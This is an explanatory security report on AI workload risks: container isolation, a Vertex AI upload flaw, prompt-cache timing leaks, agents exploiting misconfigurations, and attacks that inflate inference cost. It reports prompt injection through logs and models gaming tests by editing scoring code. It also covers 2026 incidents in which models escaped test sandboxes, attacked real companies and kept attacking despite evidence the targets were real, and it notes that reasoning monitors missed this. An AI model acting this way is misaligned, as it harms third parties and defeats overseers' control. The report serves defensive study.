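A posture tool can find an old toolkit by its version number, but may rank it too low. Many tools prioritize machines reachable from the internet, but Wiz points out that internet exposure is irrelevant here because the attack arrives inside a container. The machines to patch first are those that run containers from customers, public collections or other outside sources. An organization that runs only containers it built itself is at less risk, unless someone tampers with one of them.

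Wiz advises platforms not to rely on containers as the only barrier between customers. The 2024 flaw also affected gVisor, a stricter system for isolating containers. Wiz recommends adding at least one barrier such as a virtual machine, which separates customers more strongly because each one gets its own operating system.

### A model replaced during upload

A case from 2026 involved the Python library that Google supplies for uploading models to its Vertex AI service. Unless the developer named a storage bucket, the library chose a predictable name and didn't check who owned the bucket. *Pickle in the Middle*, by Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, explains how an outsider could exploit this to replace the model during the upload and run code on the machines that served it. The attack didn't involve a hostile container or a shared GPU, and Unit 42 found that the attacker needed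 only a Google Cloud project of their own, with no access to the victim's.

Google made the name harder to guess on March 31 and added the ownership check on April 15, in version 1.148.0. These fixes don't protect customers who still run an older copy of the library. The Hacker News (2026) therefore advises customers to look for old copies in notebooks, automated build jobs, training pipelines and production machines, and to name a bucket they control. When the article was published, neither Google's Vertex AI bulletins nor Unit 42 listed an entry for the flaw in the public catalog of vulnerabilities, so a scanner that looks only for catalogued flaws would have missed it.

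Google had patched a similar weakness in Vertex AI Experiments in February. It also involved predictable bucket names and could have let attackers steal or poison models. According to VPN Central's *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Could Let Attackers Hijack Machine Learning Model*, Google told customers they didn't need to do anything about that weakness. Customers therefore had different responsibilities for the two flaws, even though both were on the same platform and had much the same cause.

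### What a fast answer reveals

Customers can also learn about each other without running any code. While a language model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in the KV cache, which is held in GPU memory. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as the shop's system prompt, so providers keep these results and reuse them when a later prompt starts the same way. This reuse, called prompt caching, saves work and makes the first token of the answer arrive sooner.

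Suppose two companies in a lawsuit use the same provider, and one has obtained what looks like the other's draft contract. It submits the draft, and the answer starts unusually fast. If the provider shares its cache among all customers, another customer has recently submitted the same text. The company can't tell which customer it was, but it may reasonably guess that it was the other company in the lawsuit.

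In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether real services allowed this. They wrote prompts of 5,000 random letters so that nobody else could have sent the same text. A "victim" account sent a prompt, then an "attacker" account sent one with the same first 95% and a different ending, and the researchers measured the time to the first token of the reply. They compared 250 of these times with 250 for entirely new prompts, and counted caching as detected only if a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

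"Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs" reports tests of 17 providers in September and October 2024. Eight cached prompts, and seven shared a cache among all customers for at least one model. OpenAI shared the cache of a model that turns text into numbers for searching, but kept a separate cache for each organization using its chat model GPT-4o mini. On most of the affected services, response times distinguished cached prompts from new ones with an average precision of around 0.8, where guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1.

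The researchers reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending the sharing between organizations or correcting their documentation, and OpenAI fixed its search model.

This evidence shows only that an attacker who already had a long text could check whether someone had sent it. Gu and colleagues could not extract unknown prompts token by token, because they couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token and a single wrong guess ruins every later one. Each guess also enters the cache, so when the attacker repeats a measurement, a fast response may be due to the attacker's own earlier guess.

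### Intermediaries that share one key

An intermediary such as OpenRouter often forwards many customers' requests with its own key. The provider then treats those customers as one organization, so separating organizations doesn't separate them. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025. All three kept accounts apart when he called them directly. Through OpenRouter, he found cache sharing between accounts at all three, though at OpenAI only 4.8% of the requests showed it. The sharing stopped when each customer supplied their own key for the provider.

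Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *KeyPooling* the same weakness in five open-source gateways, programs that companies install to forward requests to models. None gave each customer a separate provider key by default. On OpenRouter, the researchers detected sharing for 12 of the 28 model listings they tested.

The researchers could detect a match without measuring time, because providers charge less for cached tokens and often report how many there were in the response. On one route, they also recovered eight consecutive positions of a text they had planted. That text carried only 16 bits of information, equivalent to choosing among four options eight times, so the result is still far from recovering a stranger's private text. It does show that extraction is possible under favorable conditions, which Gu and colleagues had left open.

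Intermediaries can't always fix this by buying more keys. Anthropic separates caches by workspace and allows an organization 100 workspaces, while OpenAI separates them only by organization. An intermediary with thousands of customers therefore has to let some of them share a cache, unless it adds a marker for each customer that stays with the request until it reaches the cache. If the marker came after the public part of the prompt, customers could still share that part, and Sun and colleagues estimate that costs would rise by 1.7% to 2.5%.

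Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, proposes a similar marker and estimates that it would keep 93% of the cache's benefit, though he tested the defense only in simulation. Other designs allow more sharing but leave some risk. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) detects text that several users send and selectively separates those users, but it doesn't protect a text if the attacker is the first other person to send it, as in the lawsuit. *Mirage* (2026) disguises response times once someone appears to be probing the cache, which wouldn't help where the provider also reports the number of cached tokens.

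The support assistant is also an intermediary, since it sends all its customers' messages with the shop's key. The risk is probably small, because customers see only the response time, and most of the text their prompts share is the system prompt, which should hold no secrets. Gu and colleagues found that detection fell to chance as the matching text got shorter, so a two-line question about a kettle would be hard to detect.

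### What the customer's posture tool can detect

The inside of a managed platform is the provider's responsibility, and the customer's posture tool can't look there.

| Weakness | Who has to act | What the customer's tool could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation inside a model platform | The platform | Nothing inside the platform |
| Old NVIDIA toolkit on the customer's machine | The customer | The version number |
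| Old Vertex AI library | The customer, now that Google has fixed the code | The version, if the tool scans notebooks and build machines and has a rule for it |
| Pickle file from an unknown author | The customer | The format, and some malicious code, if the tool scans model files |
| Prompt cache shared among a provider's customers | The provider | Nothing |
| One provider key for all of a gateway's customers | Whoever runs the gateway | Possibly the key settings, if the customer runs the gateway |

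Only two of the six rows are misconfigurations in the ordinary sense of a bad choice by the customer: loading a file from an unknown author and running a gateway with one key for everyone. The old toolkit and the old library have software flaws that the customer has left unpatched.

The shop can still limit the damage from a provider's fault. If it gives a platform a key to its training data, the key should grant read-only access to one bucket. A posture tool can check this because the permissions are in the shop's own account. To find out how a provider handles prompt caches, the shop can read the provider's documentation or run the timing test itself. At 2024 prices, one of Gu and colleagues' largest tests on a chat model cost between $1.69 and $8.44.

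## When the AI workload itself acts through a configuration gap

An attacker who exploits an open model server or a shared platform must first find the weak setting. Posture tools rank their findings by the threat from such an outsider, on the assumption that a workload (a program running in the cloud) behaves as it was coded to. Suppose the shop's program for emailing invoices runs on a machine that can connect to any internet address. The program contacts only the mail server, so the open network access does no harm until an intruder takes over the machine.

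The assumption fails if the shop turns the support assistant into an agent. The application then gives the model a list of tools, such as document search, order lookup and refunds, and the model writes a request to use one. The application carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model writes a reply to the customer. No programmer wrote that sequence of actions, so a reviewer can't find it in the code. If one of the tools can connect to the open network, the agent may connect to it in its first conversation, even without an intruder.

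### With and without an attacker

An attacker can steer an agent by planting text where the agent will read it. Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) describes three flaws, since fixed, in Google's Gemini assistants. One let instructions hidden in log entries influence an assistant for managing cloud resources. Logs often contain text that strangers sent to the company's servers, though engineers tend to think of logs as internal data.

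An agent can also misuse its access when nobody has attacked it. NIST points out that an agent that can run code can solve a task in many ways that the task's designers never intended. It cites METR, an AI evaluation organization that saw models raise their scores on programming tests by changing the tests or the scoring code. Scale AI, another evaluator, caught models using a search tool to look up the answers.

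On October 16, 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance on such behavior. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which highly capable agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the operator's limits, such as unauthorized financial transactions. The agencies classify an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, because an attacker gave the instruction.

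The shop's threat model needs to cover both cases, because the shop loses the money either way. Restricting what the agent can reach helps in both, while screening messages for hidden instructions helps only against an attacker. The agencies advise operators to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They wrote mainly for organizations that train or test advanced agents, but much of their advice on access would suit a shop too.

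### The settings that matter more

Firewall rules usually focus on incoming traffic, and engineers often leave outgoing traffic open because programs need updates and outside services. But outgoing rules determine which systems an agent can affect. The support assistant's machine needs to reach the model server, the document store and the refund tool, so the shop can allow those three addresses and block the rest. The three agencies recommend such an allowlist, with the traffic passing through a monitored gateway. The gateway also needs protection. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test through an unknown flaw in a gateway for software packages and reached Hugging Face's systems.

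An agent can reach any credential that its tools can read. An agent that can run commands may find keys in settings files, or use the cloud account attached to its machine, even if its task requires neither. The shop can keep a key in a separate program that adds it to approved requests, so the agent never handles the key. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the agencies' guidance neglects identity, and that each agent should have its own narrow, short-lived credential. This is a security vendor's opinion, but separate credentials have a practical advantage, because if five agents share one key, no one can tell from the activity log which of them used it.

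Tool permissions are hard to set because permission to use a tool doesn't make every use of it acceptable. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* gives the example of a purchasing agent that is allowed to compare offers but not place an order. An organization can enforce this limit by giving the agent a tool that only compares offers. It can't do so with a general tool that runs any code or contacts any website, because the agent's real permissions then include everything the machine can do.

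An approval step works only if ordinary code enforces it. If the system prompt requires the model to get an employee's approval before each refund, but the refund tool doesn't check for that approval, the shop can still pay refunds that nobody approved. The employee also needs to see the order and the amount, since the model's summary may be wrong. Requiring approval for everything weakens the check, because someone who confirms 400 refunds a day will soon stop reading them.

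### A broad and a narrow refund tool

Suppose the shop's developers first write a flexible refund tool so they won't have to change it for every special case. They give it the main key to the payment account and let the model fill in the details. A colleague proposes a narrower version.

| Setting | Broad permission | Narrow permission |
|---|---|---|
| What the model supplies | Any payment, amount and recipient | An order number and a reason from a menu |
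| How the tool identifies the customer | From what the model writes | From the customer's login |
| Who sets the amount | The model | The tool, from the order record |
| Credential | The main payment key, stored on the assistant's machine | A key that only issues refunds, stored inside the tool |
| Approval | None | An employee approves any order above $50 |
| Most that one conversation can pay out without approval | The whole balance of the payment account | The price of that customer's own refundable orders of up to $50 each |

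A customer asks a shop to refund a $30 kettle she bought 33 days ago, but the shop only accepts returns for 30 days. The narrow tool rejects the request, so the model can only explain the rule or pass the conversation to an employee. With the broad tool, an agent instructed to resolve complaints could refund $30 against some other payment and report that it had solved the problem. The shop would then have a false entry in its accounts, even though the customer did nothing dishonest.

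If the model sets the refund amount, it can also return the price of a $200 coffee machine in four $50 refunds that no employee sees. The narrow tool prevents this by applying the approval threshold to the order and blocking a second refund for the same order.

The narrow tool will still pay for a kettle that isn't broken, since no code can inspect the kettle. It also leaves more work for employees, who have to handle gifts, partly damaged orders and other cases the menu doesn't cover. In return, the shop knows in advance the most it can lose. A posture tool may not detect the difference between the two versions, because the payment company records the key's permissions outside the shop's cloud account. An engineer has to check them at the payment company.

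### The misconfigured test environments of 2026

In 2026, several AI developers found that their models had broken into real companies during security tests. Developers run these tests before release to learn how well a model can attack computers. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to retrieve a piece of information from a fictional company's machine. Irregular, a testing firm, built these exercises for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. The exercises should have had no connection to the internet, but some did.

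| Developer | Configuration error | Consequence | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (three incidents disclosed July 30) | The test machines had live internet access, although the prompt said they had none | Unauthorized access to three organizations, including a database with several hundred rows of production data; a malicious software package ran on 15 real systems | Anthropic stopped its cyber tests, then required isolation, checks before each test and live monitoring |
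| Meta (confirmed in August) | Irregular's misconfiguration gave the model internet access | The model exploited a vulnerability at another company | Irregular says it has fixed the fault |
| Google (tests in May, confirmed in September) | The model had unintended internet access, and a fictional company shared its name with a real one | Unauthorized access to three companies; Google says it did no harm | Google made sure the companies knew, and Irregular changed its testing process |

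Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company knew about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July. The two affected organizations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed the intrusions either. The models got in by basic means, such as weak passwords and interfaces without a login, so each attack combined a misconfiguration in the test environment with weak security at the target. A posture tool in either place would have covered only the weakness there.

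The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs. Checking 500 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding any of the six. Checking the network setting before the tests began would have been much easier than finding the problem afterward. Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest of these incidents had gone undetected for roughly three months. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

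*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic's post of August 31, 2026, concedes that the company had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks its testing partners to do the following:

- Run cyber tests without internet access by default, allow a connection only to the model's own interface, and keep the keys for it outside the environment.
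- Verify this configuration before every evaluation, and have the model look for ways out under close human supervision.
- Confirm that the exercise has a solution, because models often look for other routes when a target is offline.
- Write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims ("You do not have internet access").
- Monitor each run as it happens and end it if the model goes outside the permitted scope.

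The advice on wording also applies to the support assistant. The statement "You cannot refund more than $50" in its system prompt is false if the tool accepts larger amounts, and the model may discover this. The prompt should tell the model not to exceed $50, and the tool should enforce the limit.

Less is public about Meta's case. Meta confirmed it to Fortune (2026), and a statement quoted by Willison (2026) attributes it to a misconfiguration by Irregular. A press report also claimed that the model altered the other company's internal environment, but ComplexDiscovery notes that Meta had not confirmed this. In Google's case, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, the model guessed one password and found other companies' credentials in public repositories. An open outgoing connection therefore also lets a model reach more credentials.

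Irregular blamed "human oversight" for the clash between a fictional company's name and a real company's, CyberScoop reports in *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. It plans to improve its documentation and log monitoring, and to account for models acting outside their instructions in its threat models. It also says some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, since real attackers use the internet. Those tests can't rely on isolation, so monitoring and a quick way to stop the run matter more.

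Irregular counts the published cases as one underlying issue. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record that a shared cause doesn't make several break-ins a single incident. Both counts are useful for a threat model because the shared cause shows what to fix and the number of victims shows how much damage one setting can do.

Nobody yet knows how often harm by an agent starts with a configuration error. The security company Manifold had collected 59 public incidents of unintended harm by agents as of October 30, and the companies involved fully disclosed the root cause in only 24% of them, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*

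### Configuration failure or the model's conduct?

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. Much about the incidents supports this. The models had an open path to the internet, so they didn't have to break out, unlike OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face case. Their task was to attack something, and according to their prompt, everything around them was simulated. Anthropic still believes proper isolation would have prevented all the incidents.

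According to TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*, Google took a similar view and didn't classify its case as misalignment (behavior contrary to the developers' intentions), because the model stopped each time.

By September 9, Anthropic had changed its emphasis. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) blames two faults in the models' conduct: reasoning that favored whatever let them continue, and a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. The researchers restarted the model Claude Mythos 5 from points in the recorded run, with stronger evidence that its surroundings were real. Its actions changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped by itself when it recognized a real target, but in most reruns it kept attacking. This somewhat weakens Google's argument, because stopping in three cases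 doesn't show that a model will stop reliably. However, the reruns involved a different company's model.

A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute supports the conduct reading more directly, because the institute had deliberately given the models internet access. The institute found unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project, and in a later investigation it continued even when told that its target was a real person with no part in the test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's reruns from one point, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

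The two readings are compatible. The open connection let the models reach real companies, and their conduct explains why they attacked those companies. That conduct is weaker evidence of how a customer-service agent would behave, because all these models had instructions to attack and ran without their usual safeguards. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use.

If the problem is configuration, the shop can extend its existing threat model by adding outgoing connections and test environments to the diagram and checking them as strictly as anything customers use. If the agent's conduct is also a problem, the shop should also list the agent as a possible actor, even when no one has tampered with it. In Microsoft's format, the actor is the support assistant, the precondition is a refund tool that accepts any payment number, the action is refunding the wrong payment to close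 a complaint, and the consequence is lost money and a false record.

On the conduct reading, a new model version can also change the risk while every setting stays the same. In Anthropic's simulated version of a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The shop should therefore review the assistant's permissions whenever it changes the model, much as it would when giving an employee's account to someone else.

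Monitoring has to cover what the agent does as well as the reasons it gives. Anthropic found that monitors reading the models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it runs, caught such behavior reliably in tests. For refunds, the shop can use a simpler check that compares each payment with the order record and ignores the model's explanation.

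## Why some requests cost far more than others

The shop can check a refund against an order, but it has no record of how much computing a customer's question should use. One message can take 50 or more times as much computing as another of the same length, because the amount depends heavily on how much the model writes in reply.

### Prefill and decode

A model server handles each request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the GPU processes all the prompt's tokens together in one pass and stores the intermediate results in the KV cache.

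In the second stage, called decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time. On each pass, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the server picks one and adds it to the text. An answer of 300 tokens therefore takes about 300 passes. The time, memory and computing that decode needs grow roughly in line with the length of the answer (Li, Wang and colleagues, *ThinkTrap*, 2025).

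The server generates the answer until it produces the stop token, a special marker for the end of the text, or reaches a limit on output length. Neither the shop nor the customer knows in advance how many passes a request will need.

Reasoning models make the cost of a request harder to predict because they write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps are also output tokens. A one-line reply may follow several thousand tokens that the customer never sees.

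### Cost asymmetry and who pays

Suppose a provider charges $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. The table compares two requests with prompts of the same length.

| Request | Input | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 200 tokens, $0.0001 | 300 tokens, $0.00045 | $0.00055 |
| Long answer | 200 tokens, $0.0001 | 20,000 tokens, $0.03 | $0.0301 |

The second request costs about 55 times as much as the first. This ratio, between the cost of an expensive request and that of an ordinary one, is called amplification, and most experiments measure it.

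Cost asymmetry is the victim's cost divided by the attacker's. If an attacker pays one cent to rent a small computer for an hour and uses it to send the shop's support assistant 60 ordinary messages, the shop pays $0.033 and the asymmetry is 3.3. If each message instead produces a 20,000-token answer, the shop pays about $1.81 and the asymmetry is about 180. The amounts are small because the example has only one slow attacker using one account.

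High amplification doesn't always mean high asymmetry, because the attacker sometimes pays for the tokens.

| Situation | Who pays for the extra tokens |
|---|---|
| An attacker writes to the support assistant, which uses a rented model | The shop, on its bill |
| An attacker writes to the support assistant, which uses the shop's own model server | The shop, in GPU time, and possibly other customers, who may have to wait |
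| An attacker has a free or flat-rate account with the provider | The provider |
| An attacker has an account that charges per token | The attacker, although the work still occupies the provider's GPUs |
| An attacker plants text that someone else's application reads | The application's owner, or its user if the user pays per token |

An intermediary that forwards requests to a model could also lengthen the answers, and it would profit from doing so if it charges its customers per token.

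### Sponge examples

Research on sponge examples, which are inputs that waste a model's time or energy, began before chatbots were common. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues tested them on language and vision models in *Sponge Examples* (2020). An attacker knows the model's weights in a white-box attack, but can only send inputs and observe the outputs in a black-box attack.

The abstract of *Sponge Examples* reports that energy use rose by a factor of 10 to 200. A later paper, *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), puts the increase at roughly 30 times for the white-box attacks on language models. It also describes a black-box test on a commercial translation service, in which one input raised the response time from about a millisecond to several seconds and the service's operator paid for the extra work.

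A sponge example makes an image classifier use more energy by undoing a hardware optimization rather than by lengthening its output, because a classifier usually makes one pass per picture. Many of the numbers inside a neural network are zero for a typical picture, and some specialized chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. A sponge example produces more nonzero numbers, so the chip skips fewer multiplications. At worst, this removes the whole saving, so if skipping zeros normally halves energy use, a sponge example can at most double it.

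Sponge images may be easy to make. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) compares two earlier methods, one that needs full knowledge of the model and one that needs none. Its analysis of images with uniform surfaces led to simpler attacks that were about as effective and took a fraction of the computing time to prepare.

An object detector, which finds cars or people in a picture, proposes many overlapping boxes and then compares them to remove duplicates. In the simplest version, it compares every box with every other, so 100 boxes need 4,950 comparisons and 1,000 need 499,500. An attack called Phantom Sponges exploits this by altering the picture so that the detector has many more boxes to process. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such attacks, lists similar ones against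 the cameras and laser scanners of self-driving cars. The danger there is a late decision to brake, which threatens people in or near the car, rather than a larger bill.

Shumailov and colleagues recommended that designers plan for a model's worst-case energy use instead of its average. The same advice applies to the support assistant's budget, because the average cost of ordinary customers' requests last month doesn't show how much a single request can cost.

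### Answers that do not stop

With language models, the most direct way to raise the cost is to delay the stop token. Researchers first did this to translation systems, where tiny changes to a sentence could push the output to its maximum length. Attacks on chat models followed, and Zhang and colleagues sort them by what happens to the answer:

- In overthinking, the model stays on the task and eventually stops as usual, but writes far more than is useful. A support assistant might examine every possible reading of the returns policy before telling a customer that she has thirty days.
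- In unbounded drift, the task no longer controls what the model writes, or the model loses its normal way of stopping. The assistant might apologize for the broken kettle over and over until it reaches the output limit.

The two can overlap, and the survey classifies such cases by the main reason the model keeps writing. Length alone isn't enough to classify a response, since a long answer to a hard question may be neither.

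A small change in the probability of stopping can have a large effect. Suppose the model has the same chance *q* of stopping at every token, and the server cuts it off after *R* tokens. The average length of the answer is then

(1 − (1 − *q*)^*R*) / *q*.

If a model has a limit of 16,384 output tokens and a 1 in 300 chance of stopping at each token, its average response is 300 tokens long. If an attacker can reduce that chance to 1 in 20,000, the average rises to about 11,200 tokens. In real models, the chance of stopping changes with every token, but attackers still lengthen responses by reducing it.

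In *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured how much excess output an attacker could cause by only sending text and reading the replies. They trained a small neural network against Llama-2-7B to write prefixes of up to 64 tokens, then tested it on four open models. They ran each model 1,000 times with an output limit of 16,384 tokens. The baseline used the same settings without the prefix.

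| Model | Mean output, baseline | Mean output, attack | Amplification | Runs that reached the limit, baseline and attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 2,687 tokens | 11,061 tokens | 4.1 | 2.3%, 46.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,477 tokens | 8,342 tokens | 5.6 | 0.2%, 28.7% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 369 tokens | 2,055 tokens | 5.6 | 0%, 0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,671 tokens | 3,113 tokens | 1.9 | 1.8%, 0.3% |

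Manu and colleagues report severity as the Over-Generation Factor, the output length divided by the model's context window (the amount of text it is built to handle at once). Phi-3-mini has a window of 4,096 tokens, so its average output of 11,061 tokens gives a factor of 2.7. The factor is useful for comparing models with different windows, but a bill depends on the number of tokens.

The researchers also tried a method that needs fewer resources. It generates prompts of three to seven tokens, keeps those that produce the longest replies, and recombines them to make new ones. On Phi-3-mini, these prompts reached an average factor of 1.39, compared with 0.51 for random words and 0.96 for prompts that asked the model never to stop. On DeepSeek-Coder, another open model, they did no better than random words (0.49 compared with 0.50).

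The benchmark covers small models and no large commercial ones. Some of the models were trained only to continue text, with no training in finishing a reply to a user. The one Llama model trained for chat wrote more under attack but never reached the limit. The benchmark is therefore most relevant to an organization that runs a small open model on its own server, where an attack would use up GPU time.

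### Needless reasoning

An attacker can make a model reason for longer without suppressing its stop token. *OverThink* (2025) describes an attack that hides a decoy problem in text an application will read, such as a web page. The decoy is unrelated to the user's question, but the model works through it before giving the expected answer. The user notices only a longer wait, and the application's owner pays for the extra reasoning.

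Promptfoo's database of attacks on language models lists OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 among the affected models. Compared with the same kinds of questions without the decoy, reasoning tokens rose by up to 46 times on SQuAD, which asks about short passages, 27 times on FreshQA, which asks about current facts, and 12 times on MuSR, which requires several steps of reasoning. SQuAD's high figure is plausible partly because finding an answer in a passage normally takes little reasoning.

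These are maximums, and other tests have found much weaker effects. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of OverThink on three open reasoning models. On school-level math questions, the outputs were between 0.8 and 3.4 times their usual length, so some versions shortened them. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because OverThink targets applications that read documents, and the paper presents a competing attack. Still, the shop shouldn't expect its bill to rise 46-fold.

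Contradictions can have a similar effect to decoys. *CODE* (2026) describes an attack that plants contradictory material in a document store to make a model reason for longer. In the shop's case, one help article might allow returns for thirty days and another for sixty, so the assistant reasons at length about which applies. An attacker would need permission to edit an article, but an employee could cause the same problem by forgetting to delete last year's policy. Customers can cause it too, since *Inducing Overthink* reports that reasoning models also write too much when a question is incomplete or inconsistent.

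### Finding expensive prompts through an API

Li and colleagues searched for such prompts using only a model's public interface. Their program sends a 20-token prompt, counts the tokens in the reply, and uses the results to choose the next prompts. They tested it on eight models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Meta's Llama 3.2, against four other methods, such as asking hard open-ended questions. The program consistently produced the longest answers on seven of the eight models. An older sponge method did better on Llama 3.2 when the search budget was very small.

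Finding a prompt whose answer exceeded 4,000 tokens took about 10,000 tokens on four of the models and up to 100,000 on the others. Li and colleagues estimate that the search cost about $0.02 for DeepSeek R1 and $0.44 for one of OpenAI's models. It used only as many tokens as about 2 to 24 answers of the maximum length in the experiment, 4,096 tokens. An attacker who reuses the prompt could therefore soon run up a bill for the shop that exceeds the cost of the search.

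That estimate leaves out the cost of using the prompt afterward. At DeepSeek R1's listed price of $2.15 per million output tokens, an attacker with a metered account would pay about $42 an hour to get ten 32,768-token answers a minute. The attack makes more financial sense through a free account or someone else's chatbot.

The experiment compared output lengths with the 4,096-token limit instead of each model's usual output length, so it doesn't give an amplification factor. An output of 4,096 tokens also isn't extreme for a reasoning model. In Miao and colleagues' tests, the open reasoning model QwQ-32b averaged 3,956 tokens per ordinary question on one set of math problems.

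A prompt that makes one model produce a very long answer often fails on others. Li and colleagues found such prompts for a small DeepSeek version of Llama, but when they tried them on other Llama models, the answers stayed below 800 tokens. The prompts worked much better on models trained on the same DeepSeek examples, so the weakness probably came from that training and not from the Llama design. If the shop switches models, an attacker may have to search for new prompts.

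### How the newest attack compares

The Chatter Attack places about 20 mostly meaningless tokens before a question, chosen to make the model begin with a phrase of self-doubt, keep returning to that phrase, and remain uncertain about the next token. On R1-7b, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, responses averaged 8,088 tokens with the first effect alone and 13,346 with all three.

The baseline in the table is the same questions without the added tokens. Most rows use GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Terminal Bench is a set of harder computing tasks.

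| Model | Attacker's access | Questions | Baseline | Attack | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7b | Weights | GSM8K | 424 | 13,346 | 31.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Weights | GSM8K | 253 | 1,980 | 7.8 |
| QwQ-32b | Weights | GSM8K | 991 | 3,298 | 3.3 |
| OpenAI's o3 | API, with a prefix made for gpt-oss-20b | GSM8K | 363 | 798 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | API, with a prefix made for R1-7b | GSM8K | 854 | 1,060 | 1.2 |
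| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | API | GSM8K | 240 | 2,860 | 11.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | API | Terminal Bench 2.0 | 5,980 | 15,316 | 2.6 |

The best-known figure, 31.5, comes from a small model whose weights the attacker could study. The effect on DeepSeek-R1 was so small that the margins of error overlap. The results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro are more worrying, because it is a large, recent, extensively trained model and the researchers had no access to its weights. Their black-box method can't be used everywhere, though, because it appears to use the probabilities of particular tokens, which, according to Li and colleagues, popular services usually don't reveal.

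Amplification can also be a poor measure of added cost. On GSM8K, the attack multiplied DeepSeek-V4-Pro's output by 11.9 but added only about 2,600 tokens. On Terminal Bench, it multiplied the output by 2.6 but added more than 9,300 tokens. At $1.50 per million tokens, the attack adds $0.004 to the cost of each math problem and $0.014 to each computing task. Owners can therefore judge the cost better by looking at the added tokens as well as the ratio.

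The longer answers were often worse. R1-7b's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 99.4% to 70.4%, mainly because many answers reached the 16,384-token limit before giving a result. An attacker who only wants to waste the shop's money in a private conversation wouldn't care. But if the attacker planted the text in a help article, customers would notice the missing answers. OverThink avoids this problem by leaving the expected answer in place.

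The attack also shows that the survey's distinction between overthinking and unbounded drift can be hard to apply. Miao and colleagues describe a model that doubts itself and keeps reasoning, which sounds like overthinking. But in one of their examples, R1-7b received a question about a babysitter's pay, started discussing an imaginary cipher, and continued until it reached the limit. By the survey's criteria, this is unbounded drift, because the reasoning was no longer related to the question.

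### Loops of tools and agents

An agent can make one request expensive without ever writing a long answer. After each tool call, the application usually sends the model the whole conversation again, along with the tool's result. Suppose the support assistant starts with 2,000 tokens and every step adds 500. After *n* steps, it has read a total of

2,000*n* + 500 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens.

Ten steps require 42,500 input tokens, and 100 steps require 2,675,000. At $0.50 per million tokens, the cost rises from about $0.02 to $1.34, so ten times as many steps cost about 63 times as much. Prompt caching makes the repeated text cheaper, but the total cost still grows faster than the number of steps.

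If the refund tool is down and returns "try again later", an agent may keep calling it. An attacker who controls something the agent reads, such as a web page or a tool's output, could cause the same behavior deliberately without access to the model.

*OverThink* reports initial results in which decoy problems increased the reasoning tokens of coding agents by up to 12.7 times. The developer who runs the agent, or their employer, would pay for these tokens. The figure covers only the extra reasoning, so it doesn't show how much a long loop of tool calls could add to the cost.

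The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes two other attacks on agents. In LeechHijack, the attacker slips extra work into an agent's steps while its visible output stays normal. The agent's owner pays for the attacker's computing, much as in LLMjacking, but the attacker doesn't need a stolen key. CORBA targets systems of agents that message each other, using a prompt that gets each agent to pass it on. If every agent forwarded the message to two others, the tenth round would produce 1,024 copies. The support assistant works alone, so it isn't exposed to this attack unless the shop later connects it to other agents.

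Agents that operate a computer can keep costing money after the conversation ends. According to the survey, they may start background programs with no stopping condition. The owner then pays for machine time that a count of the model's tokens wouldn't include.

Researchers know less about the resources agents use than about those used to produce a single answer. Zhang and colleagues found little analysis of how an agent's separate parts use resources, and its memory is still largely unexplored.

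### Models made expensive in training

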